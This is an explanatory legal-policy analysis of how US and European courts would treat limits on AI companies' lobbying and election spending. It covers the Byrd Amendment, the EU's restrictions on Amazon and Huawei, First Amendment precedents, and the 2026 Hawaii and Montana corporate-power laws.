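The Byrd Amendment of 1989 bars recipients of federal contracts, grants or loans from spending that money to influence officials or members of Congress over the award, extension or change of such funding. Recipients of larger awards must certify that they haven't done so and disclose any outside lobbyists they paid from other funds. The penalty was originally $10,000 to $100,000 per violation, and the government adjusts those amounts for inflation.

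An AI company can easily obey the amendment. A developer with a $200 million defence contract and billions of dollars in other revenue can use that other revenue to pay its lobbyists. The rule matters much more to a university laboratory or a nonprofit funded mostly by grants, because it may have little other money. The amendment also concerns lobbying for federal awards, so a company that lobbies against an audit requirement isn't breaking it. Separate contracting rules stop companies from billing the government for the cost of lobbying on legislation.

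Congress could extend the amendment to AI requirements by barring companies from using federal money to oppose safety rules. This would achieve very little, because companies could still oppose the rules with their own money. A condition that also covered their own money would have more effect, but companies would then have to give up a constitutional right to win a contract.

### Amazon's passes in the European Parliament

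The European Parliament issues long-term passes to registered lobbyists. In February 2024 it withdrew all 14 of Amazon's after the company repeatedly declined to attend hearings about working conditions in its warehouses. Parliament had done this to only one company before, Monsanto in 2017, according to The Good Lobby's *Amazon lobbyists banned from the European Parliament* (2024).

The European Parliament extended Amazon's lobbying ban after the company failed to send its most senior executives to another hearing, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon's European Parliament lobbying ban extended*. Amazon took part in a hearing on 28 January 2026, and in March Parliament began restoring its passes, according to Agence Europe's *Amazon lobbyists should, in principle, regain their permanent European Parliament access badges* (2026). The ban may have helped bring Amazon to the hearing, but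 that took almost two years.

The ban probably had little effect on Amazon's lobbying, as The Good Lobby predicted at the time. Amazon's lobbyists could still call members of Parliament, meet them elsewhere and work through trade associations. EUobserver reported that some of the officials who approved the ban worried that the lobbyists would find other ways into the building.

Revoking lobbyists' passes is a more useful penalty in a parliament that can't force a company to appear than in Congress, which can subpoena executives. When Huang declined to testify in June 2026, the Senate Banking Committee could have tried to compel him with a subpoena, which would have been much more direct than barring Nvidia's lobbyists from the building.

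### The EU's action against Huawei

Huawei, which makes telecommunications equipment and AI chips, lost its access to the European Parliament over alleged bribery there. In March 2025 police raided premises in Belgium and Portugal as part of the investigation. According to Energy Daily, Parliament immediately suspended access for Huawei's nine accredited lobbyists as a precaution. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, told its staff not to meet the company.

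In April the Commission extended its ban to anyone acting on Huawei's behalf. Huawei belonged to 22 associations, according to Report.az's *European Commission blacklists lobby groups tied to Huawei*, and any of them could have carried its arguments to officials. The associations had to choose between Huawei and their own access to the Commission. SolarPower Europe, which represents the solar industry, began expelling the company in May. It suspended the proceedings in October after Huawei agreed to stay out of the association's activities, according to pv magazine's *SolarPower Europe suspends exclusion proceedings for Huawei* (2025).

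The Commission's rule covered the indirect route that Parliament's rule had left open. Despite Parliament's suspension, a Huawei representative might also still enter on a visitor's pass, according to The European Conservative's *EU Cuts Huawei Lobby Ties Amid Corruption Scandal and Security Fears*.

The bribery case has moved slowly. Belgian prosecutors allege that Huawei lobbyists paid members of the European Parliament to sign letters defending the company, which faced restrictions on its 5G equipment. In June 2026 Parliament voted 344 to 234 to lift the immunity of one Italian member, Fulvio Martusciello, who denies wrongdoing (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU strips immunity from Italian MEP in Huawei bribery probe*). It refused to lift the immunity of three others, although two of them had asked it to (iefimerida, *Huawei-gate*).

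An American version could tell Commerce Department officials not to meet a chip company while prosecutors pursued bribery charges against it, and to meet its trade association only if the company stayed out. That would put strong pressure on the association's other members, who had done nothing wrong. It would also punish the company before a trial, and an innocent company could lose months of contact while officials wrote the rules for its products. Letting the company send written comments for publication would reduce that harm.

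Amazon lost access to Parliament for refusing to answer questions, and Huawei lost access to the EU institutions over alleged bribery. Neither company lost access for opposing a law. An administration with the same power over AI companies could use it against a developer that criticised its policies, so a statute would need to list the grounds for a ban and let the company challenge it before an independent body.

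## What courts allow

Michigan's utilities sued two days after voters approved Proposal 2, and AI companies would probably challenge a limit on their lobbying just as quickly. In the United States, the case would depend on the First Amendment, which protects the speech and petition rights of corporations as well as people. Courts have already ruled on most kinds of limits, but almost always in cases about other industries.

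### How closely judges look

When a law restricts political speech, a judge asks how good the government's reason is and how well the law fits that reason. The government has to prove its case on both points, and the more the law burdens speech, the more proof the government needs.

Under strict scrutiny, the hardest test, the government needs a compelling reason for its law, and the law must be the least restrictive way to serve it. Judges apply this test to laws that stop people from speaking about politics, such as a lobbying ban or a cap on independent expenditures, and the government usually loses. Limits on contributions to candidates and parties get a somewhat easier test, "closely drawn" scrutiny, because a donor who can't give more to a senator can still praise her in public. Disclosure rules get "exacting" scrutiny, which requires a substantial connection between the rule and an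 important public purpose. If the government merely declines to pay for someone's speech, almost any sensible reason is enough.

Courts' less strict tests have become harder to pass. On 30 June 2026, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (*NRSC*), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down limits on what a political party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. It had upheld the same limits in 2001. The majority said that even "closely drawn" scrutiny requires a restriction to be necessary, proportionate and narrowly tailored.

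The majority's reasons matter more for AI companies than the party rules do. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that Congress may restrict campaign money only to prevent quid pro quo corruption (trading money for official acts) or its appearance. Congress may not act to reduce donors' influence or access, or to even up the two sides of a debate. So American courts won't accept one of the most natural arguments for limiting AI companies' election spending, that a few organised companies drown out a large unorganised public.

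*NRSC* also makes evidence of corruption more important. Most states let parties coordinate freely with candidates, and the majority took the lack of any known corruption by that route as a strong sign that the danger was speculative. Lawyers for the Democratic Party had called the potential for corruption "obvious", according to OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026). A new limit on AI companies would have the same weakness, since nobody has shown that Leading the Future or Public First traded money for a vote. Congress also couldn't justify the limit by pointing to the FEC's inability to open investigations, because the majority said that weak enforcement of existing rules doesn't justify broader restrictions on speech.

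*NRSC* concerned campaign money rather than lobbying, so it may not rule out Richard Hasen's argument for limiting lobbying on the ground that it makes the country poorer. But the argument would be unlikely to succeed, because lower courts have applied campaign finance rules when judging lobbying limits.

The decision also changes where political money is likely to go. A person may give a national party committee $44,300 a year but a candidate only $3,500 per election, and the party can now spend as much as it likes in coordination with the candidate. *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, says super PACs may become relatively less important as a result but will remain a key part of the system. If super PACs do become less important, a limit aimed only at them would miss more of AI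 executives' money than it would have a year earlier.

### Disclosure

The governing case on lobbying disclosure is *United States v. Harriss* (1954). Prosecutors had charged a commodities trader, several associates and a farm group with failing to report money spent on influencing Congress. The Supreme Court upheld the reporting law by five votes to three, after reading it to cover only direct contact with Congress and organised letter-writing campaigns. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that Congress wanted to know who was being hired, who was paying and how much, so that members could judge the pressure on them, and that it had not tried to ban that pressure.

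Courts have extended the same reasoning to elections. In *Citizens United*, eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules while the Court struck down the spending ban. In *Yamada v. Weaver* (2012), a federal judge in Hawaii applied that ruling to A-1 A-Lectrician, an electrical company that had bought three newspaper ads naming candidates for roughly $3,000 each. The company objected to registering as a political committee and to printing a statement that the candidates hadn't approved the ads. The judge upheld both requirements.

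On these precedents, Congress could probably require itemised lobbying reports and make super PACs name their AI funders in their ads. A public log of officials' meetings would be legally safer still, because the officials themselves would have to keep it.

Courts strike down disclosure rules that collect names without a good enough reason. California used to require charities to give the attorney general the names of their largest donors, but the state hardly ever used the lists to start an investigation. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the requirement was too broad, given the risk to donors. In 2019, a federal appeals court ruled that Missouri couldn't force an unpaid activist to register as a lobbyist, since there was no money to disclose. Courts would probably uphold a law requiring Public First Action to name people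 whose large gifts ended up in elections, but a law requiring every AI nonprofit to file its donor list would closely resemble California's.

### Subsidies and taxes

Governments don't have to help pay for lobbying. In *Cammarano v. United States* (1959), beer and liquor dealers had paid for publicity against ballot measures that threatened their businesses, then deducted the cost from their taxable income. The Supreme Court unanimously let the tax authorities refuse the deduction, which left the dealers free to campaign with their own money.

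The Court took the same view of nonprofits in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983). Taxation With Representation, a nonprofit, wanted its donors to get tax deductions for gifts that would pay for lobbying. The justices unanimously ruled against it, and three of them stressed that it could still lobby through a separate affiliate funded by nondeductible gifts.

These cases make it easy to defend state laws that stop utilities from charging customers for lobbying, and the Byrd Amendment's ban on using federal funds to seek more federal funds. They would also protect a rule against using federal money to oppose AI requirements, because companies could still lobby with their own money.

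Senator Warren's lobbying tax is different because it would charge companies for lobbying. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a tax like it. The closest precedent is probably *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), which concerned a special tax on the paper and ink that publishers used. The state exempted the first $100,000 of paper and ink each year, so a few large newspapers paid nearly all of the tax. The Court struck it down, partly because a tax that falls on a few speakers gives the government a way to punish them. Warren's tax would similarly exempt the first $500,000 of lobbying spending. She could reply that the press has a special place in the Constitution and that her tax would apply to companies regardless of what they lobbied for. A judge might accept those arguments, but the case would be hard to win.

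Warren's plan to give the revenue to the agencies that companies lobby against has another legal problem. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona rule that gave publicly funded candidates extra money when their privately funded opponents spent more. The justices thought candidates might spend less if every extra dollar also helped the other side. Warren's plan would discourage companies from lobbying against AI rules in the same way. The comparison isn't exact, because an agency isn't a rival candidate and has to answer a company's objections anyway. Still, in the contest model of lobbying, giving the revenue to the other side had a much larger effect than the tax itself, so the most effective part of the plan is also one of the most vulnerable to a legal challenge.

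### Conditions on a company's own money

A government that can't ban a company's lobbying might instead make silence a condition of a contract or grant. The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions limits such conditions. The leading modern case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had given billions of dollars to groups fighting HIV abroad, on condition that each adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some of the groups worked with sex workers and feared losing their trust.

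The Supreme Court struck down the condition by six votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. By this reasoning, the Pentagon can refuse to reimburse an AI developer's lobbying costs, but it can't require the developer to stop using its subscription revenue to lobby against audits.

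Roberts admitted that this line isn't always clear, because a government can describe almost any programme broadly enough to include the condition it wants. An agency could claim to be buying "responsible AI services" and argue that a supplier who fights safety rules is not providing them. The Court anticipated this tactic, and judges would probably reject it. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War raised the related question of whether officials may punish a supplier for what it has already said.

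### Gifts from contractors

In *Wagner v. FEC* (2015), 11 judges of the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously upheld the contractor contribution ban, although it too might look like an unconstitutional condition, since a company gives up a form of political participation when it takes a contract. The case involved three people with federal contracts, one of them a law professor, who wanted to make political contributions. The judges relied on a history of contract scandals going back to the 1930s. They accepted that the ban prevents companies from buying contracts and protects contractors from officials who press them for donations.

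But the plaintiffs in *Wagner* didn't challenge the ban on giving to super PACs, so the ruling doesn't settle whether that part of the ban is constitutional. The Hawaii judge in *Yamada* ruled on both kinds of giving. A-1 held state contracts and had given $20,100 to 14 state candidates before the 2010 primary. It argued that it wanted to give only to candidates who neither awarded nor oversaw its contracts, but the judge upheld Hawaii's ban, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. In the same order, the judge blocked a $1,000 cap on two individuals' gifts to a committee that made only independent expenditures.

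Covington thinks *NRSC* further weakens the federal ban on contractors' gifts to super PACs. If independent spending can't corrupt a candidate, a gift to a group that only spends independently shouldn't be able to either. The current Supreme Court would probably agree. The counterargument is that a contractor's gift can look like payment for a contract whatever route it takes. A voter might reasonably wonder, for example, about AMD's gift to Trump's main super PAC. Protecting contractors from pressure to donate is a separate reason for the ban, and it applies as much to gifts to super PACs as to gifts to candidates. The super PAC part of the ban matters most for AI companies because most of the industry's election money goes through super PACs.

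Courts have allowed governments to extend a ban on contractors' campaign contributions to the contractors' executives. After a corruption scandal involving contractors brought down Connecticut's governor in 2004, the state banned contributions to candidates from contractors, their senior executives, and the executives' spouses and dependent children. A federal appeals court upheld that part of the law in *Green Party of Connecticut v. Garfield* (2010). It struck down a similar ban on lobbyists' contributions because the scandal hadn't involved lobbyists.

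The Connecticut case should help Michigan defend the part of Proposal 2 that covers family members. It also shows why the utilities insist that the campaign produced no evidence of corruption. Michigan's best reply might be to cite the FirstEnergy scandal in neighbouring Ohio, since judges often look at what has happened in other states.

### Corporate election spending

Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit, made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it on cable television during the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations from using their own money to broadcast material about a candidate just before an election. The Supreme Court voted 5–4 to strike down that ban and the wider ban on corporations' independent expenditures. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that political speech doesn't lose its protection because the speaker is a corporation, and that spending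 without a candidate's involvement doesn't lead to corruption. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the dissenters that corporations can't vote or hold office and that legislatures had long treated them differently from people.

Under Citizens United v. FEC, a lower court would have to strike down a federal law that banned AI companies from independent election spending. Hawaii and Montana have tried to avoid that ruling by changing what powers corporations have instead of forbidding them to speak.

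Foreign citizens are the main exception. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a Canadian lawyer and a foreign doctor working in New York on temporary visas wanted to contribute to candidates, and the lawyer also wanted to print flyers supporting President Obama. A three-judge court ruled against them. In the court's opinion, Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, wrote that the United States may keep foreign citizens out of the process of governing itself. The Supreme Court affirmed without hearing argument. The ban they challenged covers spending to elect or defeat candidates, and Kavanaugh said the court wasn't deciding whether Congress could ban foreigners' issue advertising.

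Minnesota tried to apply this exception to companies. A 2023 law, based on a model written by the campaign group Free Speech For People, would have kept a business out of campaigns unless its chief executive certified that foreigners held less than 5 percent of its shares. A federal judge suspended the law that December and permanently blocked it on 7 February 2025, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supported the challenge. Free Speech For People says the decision tramples on a state's right to protect its self-government from foreign interference, and notes that it doesn't bind other states. But in July 2025 a federal appeals court also ruled against a Maine law aimed at companies partly owned by foreign governments. The court objected that the law would silence American companies even when the foreign shareholders had no say in their political spending.

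A 5 percent foreign-ownership threshold would probably cover every large listed technology company, since foreign investors own a lot of American stock. Reformers like the idea because of that breadth, which is also why it fails in court. A law limited to companies that foreigners control would have a better chance, but it would not cover Nvidia, Meta or Alphabet.

### Former officials who lobby

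Courts have treated even cooling-off laws, a seemingly modest limit, severely. Tom Brinkman left the Ohio legislature in 2008 and wanted to lobby it, unpaid, for an anti-tax group. Ohio barred former members from representing anyone else before the legislature for a year after they left. In *Brinkman v. Budish* (2010), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio applied strict scrutiny. It accepted that preventing corruption could justify a limit on paid lobbying, but rejected Ohio's other justification, that former members have unequal access to their old colleagues.

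The judge found that Ohio hadn't shown why a year was the right period, and that the law covered too much by including unpaid advocates. She pointed out that a state court had upheld an earlier Ohio law in 1979, but that law covered only matters the official had personally worked on. She struck down the entire ban. Ohio's Joint Legislative Ethics Committee says the ban is still in the state code, but nobody may enforce it.

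In *Miller v. Ziegler* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit ruled against Missouri's two-year ban on lobbying by former officials as it applied to three plaintiffs. They included Rocky Miller, an engineer and former legislator whom an environmental company wanted to hire to seek a small change to a permitting law, and a clerk who kept committee records. Missouri admitted that it had no evidence for its claim that former officials' lobbying leads to corruption. The only real case of bribery in the state that its expert cited involved a speaker of the Missouri House who took money while in office, which the ban would not have stopped.

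The Eighth Circuit also said the ban was too narrow because it allowed occasional lobbying, which carries a similar risk. It was too broad because it treated clerks like legislators and barred them from lobbying officials they had never worked with. The judges suggested that a shorter ban might have been enough for Missouri, such as North Carolina's six months or New Mexico's one year. But the Ohio judge had not accepted a one-year ban, so it is unclear how long a ban may last.

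A 2018 amendment to Florida's constitution bars sitting officials from lobbying other government bodies for pay and makes former officials wait six years before lobbying for pay. WLRN's *Judge blocks lobbying restrictions on state and local officials* (2023) reports that a judge blocked the rule for sitting officials, two of whom had sued, but left the six-year rule in place. An appeals court later let Florida enforce the blocked rule during its appeal, except against one of the plaintiffs, according to WUSF (2023). The appeals judges had heard arguments by March 2025, according to State and Federal Communications' *Florida’s Ban on Lobbying by Elected Officials on Appeal* (2025).

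The research on former Senate staff doesn't help the defenders of these laws much, because it shows that clients pay for access, and courts have said that access is not corruption.

Congress could write an AI rule that avoids most of these objections. It could bar an official who worked on a chip export rule from being paid to contact the Commerce Department about that rule for a year. This would resemble the older Ohio law, which survived. Congress could also hold hearings first and collect any evidence that officials had been lenient with companies that later hired them. Missouri's and Florida's bans came through ballot measures, and the Eighth Circuit noted that Missouri's had no legislative findings to support it. A ban on privately advising a company would be harder to defend, since it would restrict conversations that don't involve an official.

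### Refusing to meet or appoint lobbyists

Officials have much more freedom to decide whom they listen to. A Minnesota law required public colleges to "meet and confer" with their instructors' union about policy and excluded other instructors from those sessions. Some of those instructors sued, and in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they had no constitutional right to make the government listen. Under *Knight*, Jeffrey Kessler could limit his staff's meetings with chip companies, and a health ministry could apply the tobacco rules to AI developers. Maggie Blackhawk's historical argument that petitioners deserve consideration and a response is therefore a proposal to change the law.

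Excluding people because they lobby is riskier. The Obama administration barred registered lobbyists from serving on government advisory committees, including those that advise on trade. Several lobbyists sued. A lower court dismissed their case, but a federal appeals court revived it in *Autor v. Pritzker* (2014). The judges said *Knight* didn't apply because the lobbyists were objecting to having to choose between a committee seat and their right to petition, not demanding that anyone listen to them. That August, before a final ruling, the administration changed its policy to let lobbyists serve as representatives of companies and other groups.

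A government that wants an independent AI advisory board would do better to exclude anyone with a financial stake in the industry than to exclude registered lobbyists. A financial-stake rule would be easier to defend in court, and it would also exclude chief executives like Jensen Huang, whom a rule about registered lobbyists would miss.

### Joint campaigns and lawsuits

Antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing on prices but not from lobbying together. In the 1950s, railroads ran a publicity campaign against truckers and disguised some of it as the work of independent groups. The truckers sued under antitrust law, but in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the law does not apply to a campaign for legislation, even a deceptive one meant to hurt competitors. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended this rule to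 joint efforts to influence executive officials, and later cases extended it to lawsuits. Lawyers call this rule the Noerr-Pennington doctrine.

The doctrine does not protect sham lawsuits, which are suits that no reasonable person could expect to win and that a company files to burden a competitor through the process itself. xAI's suit against Colorado would fall well outside this exception, since the Justice Department joined it. AI companies can therefore safely ask Congress together for preemption, or for the antitrust protection that OpenAI wants for companies that share information. The doctrine would not cover an agreement between the companies to slow their work down.

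The antitrust immunity for petitioning government may not protect companies when they write private standards. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a private standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected petitioning, although many governments copied that body's standards into law. AI laws may come to rely on technical standards from similar bodies, so antitrust law could limit some industry influence that lobbying rules don't cover.

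### Whether a security purpose changes the answer

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned an American group that wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the government lists as a terrorist organisation, how to use international law and petition the United Nations. Federal law made this a crime. The Supreme Court upheld the law as applied to the group, six to three, even though it punished speech, and deferred to the government's judgment that such training could help terrorists. The case is the best precedent for arguing that courts would defer to the government on AI security.

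The government also won *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), a challenge to a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and upheld the law unanimously. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's reason for the law, keeping data on 170 million Americans from China, was unrelated to what people said on the app.

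Neither case settles how courts should treat a limit on domestic lobbying. The law in *Humanitarian Law Project* covered only work done with or for a foreign terrorist group. People could still praise the group independently, and the Court said it wasn't suggesting that Congress could apply the same ban to domestic organisations. In *TikTok* the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow. A law against lobbying to weaken AI security rules would single out speech by subject, and perhaps by viewpoint, and it would apply to Americans addressing their own government, which is close to the centre of what the First Amendment protects.

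A security purpose would do more to justify limits on foreign influence. When Nvidia's top lawyer passed on Alibaba's and ByteDance's views about the H200 licence terms to American officials, he was conveying foreign companies' requests. A rule requiring him to disclose this, or requiring officials to refuse such requests, would fit well with *Harriss* and *Knight*, and the reasoning in *Bluman* and *TikTok* would also support it.

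### Europe

European courts accept a reason for limits on lobbying that American courts reject. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression, and Article 11 protects assembly and association, for companies as well as people. Governments may restrict these rights if the law is clear, the aim is legitimate, and the restriction is necessary in a democratic society, which in practice means proportionate.

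In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld, by nine votes to eight, Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, which had stopped an animal rights group from running an advert. The judges accepted that a state may stop wealthy groups from distorting public debate, and noted that the group could still use newspapers, the internet and leaflets. By contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in 2026 that restricting some speakers to enhance the voice of others is "wholly foreign to the First Amendment".

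The European Court of Human Rights limits how far governments can restrict election spending. In *Bowman v. United Kingdom* (1998), an anti-abortion campaigner had distributed leaflets about election candidates' views, and British law allowed people like her to spend only £5 on such material. The court found this disproportionate. A government bound by the European Convention on Human Rights could probably cap AI companies' election spending at a reasonable level but couldn't ban it almost entirely.

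Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects the freedom to conduct a business, which the Court of Justice treats as one of the weaker rights. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the court let the EU require a broadcaster with exclusive football rights to give competitors access to short clips for news and charge no more than the direct cost of providing it. The court found that the public interest in information outweighed the broadcaster's business interest. A lobbying tax or a mandatory register would be a smaller burden than that requirement.

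The Charter also gives companies registered in the EU a right to petition the European Parliament, and requires EU institutions to hear people before taking individual measures against them. A company in Huawei's position could use the right to be heard to contest a ban on meetings imposed before any trial. Parliament's decision to withdraw Amazon's passes would be easier to defend, because Parliament first gave the company several chances to appear.

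### The likely fate of each limit

The predictions below are for American courts. Judges in Europe would probably allow more, especially on election spending and taxes.

| Limit | Governing case | Likely fate |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of lobbying and large political gifts | *Harriss* | Survives if it is no broader than it needs to be |
| No tax deduction or public money for lobbying | *Cammarano* and *Regan* | Survives |
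| Tax on heavy lobbying | None directly; *Minneapolis Star* is closest | Probably fails, especially if the money funds the other side |
| Contract terms that restrict lobbying with a company's own money | *Alliance for Open Society* | Fails |
| Ban on contractors' gifts to candidates and parties | *Wagner* | Survives |
| Ban on contractors' gifts to super PACs | Unsettled | In doubt, and more so since *NRSC* |
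| Ban on companies' independent election spending | *Citizens United* | Fails |
| Ban on election spending by companies with small foreign stakes | The 2025 Minnesota ruling | Fails at 5 percent, but might survive for foreign-controlled companies |
| Cooling-off period for all lobbying | *Brinkman* and *Miller* | Often fails |
| Cooling-off period for paid work on an official's own past matters | The 1979 Ohio ruling | Probably survives |
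| Officials limiting or logging their meetings | *Knight* | Survives if it applies to all sides |
| Excluding registered lobbyists from advisory bodies | *Autor* | In doubt; a rule against financial conflicts is safer |
| Penalties for joint lobbying or for suing | Noerr-Pennington doctrine | Fails unless the lawsuit is a sham |

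## Hawaii and Montana laws against corporate election spending

Since *Citizens United*, American governments have been unable to ban companies' independent election spending. Hawaii and Montana are trying to get the same result as a ban through company law. Both states adopted laws in 2026 that will take away the power to spend money on elections from corporations, unions, nonprofits and similar bodies, known as artificial persons. Opponents are challenging both laws in federal court.

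### The corporate power theory

Tom Moore, a former FEC lawyer now at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, developed the theory behind the laws. Under his theory, people have rights whether or not a state grants them, but corporations exist only through state statute and have only the powers the state gives them. The center's *Introducing CAP's Plan To Beat Citizens United* argues that *Citizens United* was about rights, not powers. If a state stops granting companies the power to spend on politics, there is no corporate political spending for the government to restrict. The center claims that this approach makes *Citizens United* irrelevant without overturning it.

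The theory draws on Chief Justice John Marshall's 1819 opinion in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, where he wrote that a corporation has only the properties that its charter gives it. The Supreme Court ruled for the college and stopped New Hampshire from rewriting its charter. States responded by reserving the right to change the charters they grant, and those provisions are effectively still in force, according to Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United* (2026). Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, says there that states confined corporations to narrow purposes until the early 20th century, and that nobody thought those limits were impermissible.

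This history shows that states can withhold powers, but not that they can withhold any power for any reason. Courts would surely strike down a state law that withheld only the power to criticise the governor, so Moore's side has to argue that withholding all election spending, whatever position it supports, is different. The Supreme Court heard something like this argument in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), when it struck down a Massachusetts law that barred companies from spending on most ballot questions. Justice William Rehnquist relied on Marshall's opinion in his dissent. However, Massachusetts had written its law as a criminal ban rather than a change to corporate powers.

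### What the two laws do

The Hawaii House passed Act 11 with only one vote against it, according to Ballotpedia. Montana voters approved their state's version, Initiative 194, by 65 percent to 35, according to Thomas's *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues*. The table compares the text of Act 11 (Hawaii State Legislature, *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons*, 2026) with that of Initiative 194 (Montana Secretary of State, *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)*).

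| | Hawaii's Act 11 | Montana's Initiative 194 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 14 May 2026 | 3 November 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Companies, nonprofits, limited partnerships, cooperatives and credit unions | Companies, nonprofits, partnerships, trusts and trade associations |
| What is banned | Spending money or "anything of value" for or against candidates, parties, political committees or ballot questions | Much the same |
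| Exemptions | Individuals, news and commentary, and committees that exist only for politics | Individuals, news and commentary, and political committees |
| Out-of-state bodies | Covered if they do business or own property in the state, or pay for election activity there | Much the same |
| Penalty | Officials choose, from extra reporting up to dissolution | Automatic loss of privileges that Montana law grants |
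| If a court rejects the out-of-state rule | The whole Act falls | The rest survives |

The most important privilege at stake in Montana is limited liability, which protects a company's owners from its debts. A Montana company that spent $5,000 on a mayoral race would lose this protection. To get it back, the company would have to give up the full $5,000, certify that it would obey the law in future and meet any other conditions the state set.

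This penalty would hurt local companies much more than AI developers. The initiative removes only privileges that Montana law confers, although the ballot summary described the penalty as forfeiture of "all privileges to do business in Montana". A company incorporated in Delaware gets its limited liability from Delaware. Montana's attorney general could still seek a court order against it and make it give up the money. Hawaii's officials have more options against an out-of-state company, since they can suspend its right to operate in the state or bar it from state contracts.

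Hawaii's out-of-state rule also makes the Act vulnerable. If the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which is based in Washington, D.C., won a final judgment that Hawaii couldn't apply the rule to it, the entire Act would be invalid, even for Hawaii companies. Legislators may have wanted to avoid restricting local businesses while outsiders kept spending, which could happen in Montana if a court struck down only the out-of-state part of the initiative.

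A different clause applies if a court strikes down another part of Act 11 and so restores a class of companies' power to spend on elections. The law's grant of powers to that class would then also have no effect. Read literally, this could leave ordinary Hawaii companies without a clear statutory power to sign contracts or own property. A judge might therefore hesitate to strike down part of the law, or might do so and refuse to enforce this clause.

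The wording of Act 11 doesn't always fit the theory behind it. According to a Hawaii State Legislature committee report, negotiators replaced language revoking and regranting companies' powers with language prohibiting election spending. The final Act mostly returned to the language of powers, but it still orders limited liability partnerships not to engage in election activity. That looks like an ordinary ban on speech, which Moore's approach was supposed to avoid.

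### AI donors under Montana's text

An AI company that wants to help a Montana legislative candidate who opposes mandatory audits can't give money to the candidate, buy its own ads or give to a super PAC for that race. Akintola, in *Lawsuit Challenges Montana's New Ban on Corporate, Union, and Nonprofit Spending*, writes that companies would have to funnel their money through a political committee, but the initiative also bars them from spending to support a committee.

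The company's founder can do all of these things with personal money. Greg Brockman could keep funding Leading the Future's work in Montana, and its super PACs could keep spending there. Andreessen Horowitz would have to stop, but its two founders could give the same amount themselves. Earlier state bans had little measurable effect on which party won, and personal donations are one way to get around a new ban.

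Money from companies and individuals is often held in the same account. If a national super PAC raised $50 million from companies and $50 million from individuals, then spent $1 million in Montana, it could say that the $1 million came from individuals. The initiative applies to outside bodies that "directly or indirectly" finance election spending in the state, but it does not set out a method for tracing the money. Montana's secretary of state has to write the enforcement rules and could include a tracing method in them.

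The initiative would also restrict the side that wants more AI regulation. Public First Action, as a nonprofit, couldn't buy election ads in Montana or fund super PACs for races there. Its anonymous donors could give to a super PAC instead, but only under their own names. The law would therefore achieve some of what disclosure proposals aim for, at least for individual donors.

The Montana initiative covers attempts to influence "a vote of the electorate", so companies could still lobby legislators, the governor and regulators. A trade association could ask Montana's governor to veto an AI bill, as CCIA did in Connecticut. Companies might also be able to oppose an AI ballot initiative while its supporters are still collecting signatures, because the ban on ballot spending seems to begin only when the state certifies a question or submits it to voters.

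If a state can withhold a corporation's power to spend on elections, it might use the same argument to withhold the power to hire lobbyists or to sue over an AI law. Act 11 lists suing among the powers that Hawaii grants to corporations. Neither Hawaii nor Montana has tried to withhold these powers, and doing so would conflict directly with the right to petition. But judges may be reluctant to accept the theory if they can't see what limits it.

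The initiative's effect on federal races is less clear. It covers candidates "in an election held in this state" and makes no exception for candidates for Congress. La Nación's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* reports that the initiative applies to federal elections. However, federal campaign finance law overrides state law on elections to federal office. Montana could reply that it is regulating companies, not elections, but that would be hard to argue when the law's stated purpose is to protect "the people's political process". If federal law prevails, the initiative will not restrict much of the AI industry's election spending, since the two main networks concentrated on congressional races in 2026.

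### Objections and replies

The Grassroot Institute of Hawaii, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that Act 11 punishes people for joining together to speak. Its *Act 11* says that the Institute couldn't campaign against a constitutional amendment creating a statewide property tax, and that the law is so vague that educational material about legislation could count as election activity if it mentions an elected official. The vagueness objection is strongest for material such as a scorecard rating legislators shortly before an election, and weaker for research on a bill, because the Act doesn't cover votes in the legislature.

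The Institute's third complaint is that the Act favours the press over other speakers. But the exemption covers genuine commentary in blogs as well as newspapers and broadcasts, so it might protect the Institute's own articles. It might also let an AI company publish a post on its website attacking a candidate for governor, unless a court decided that the post wasn't "bona fide" commentary.

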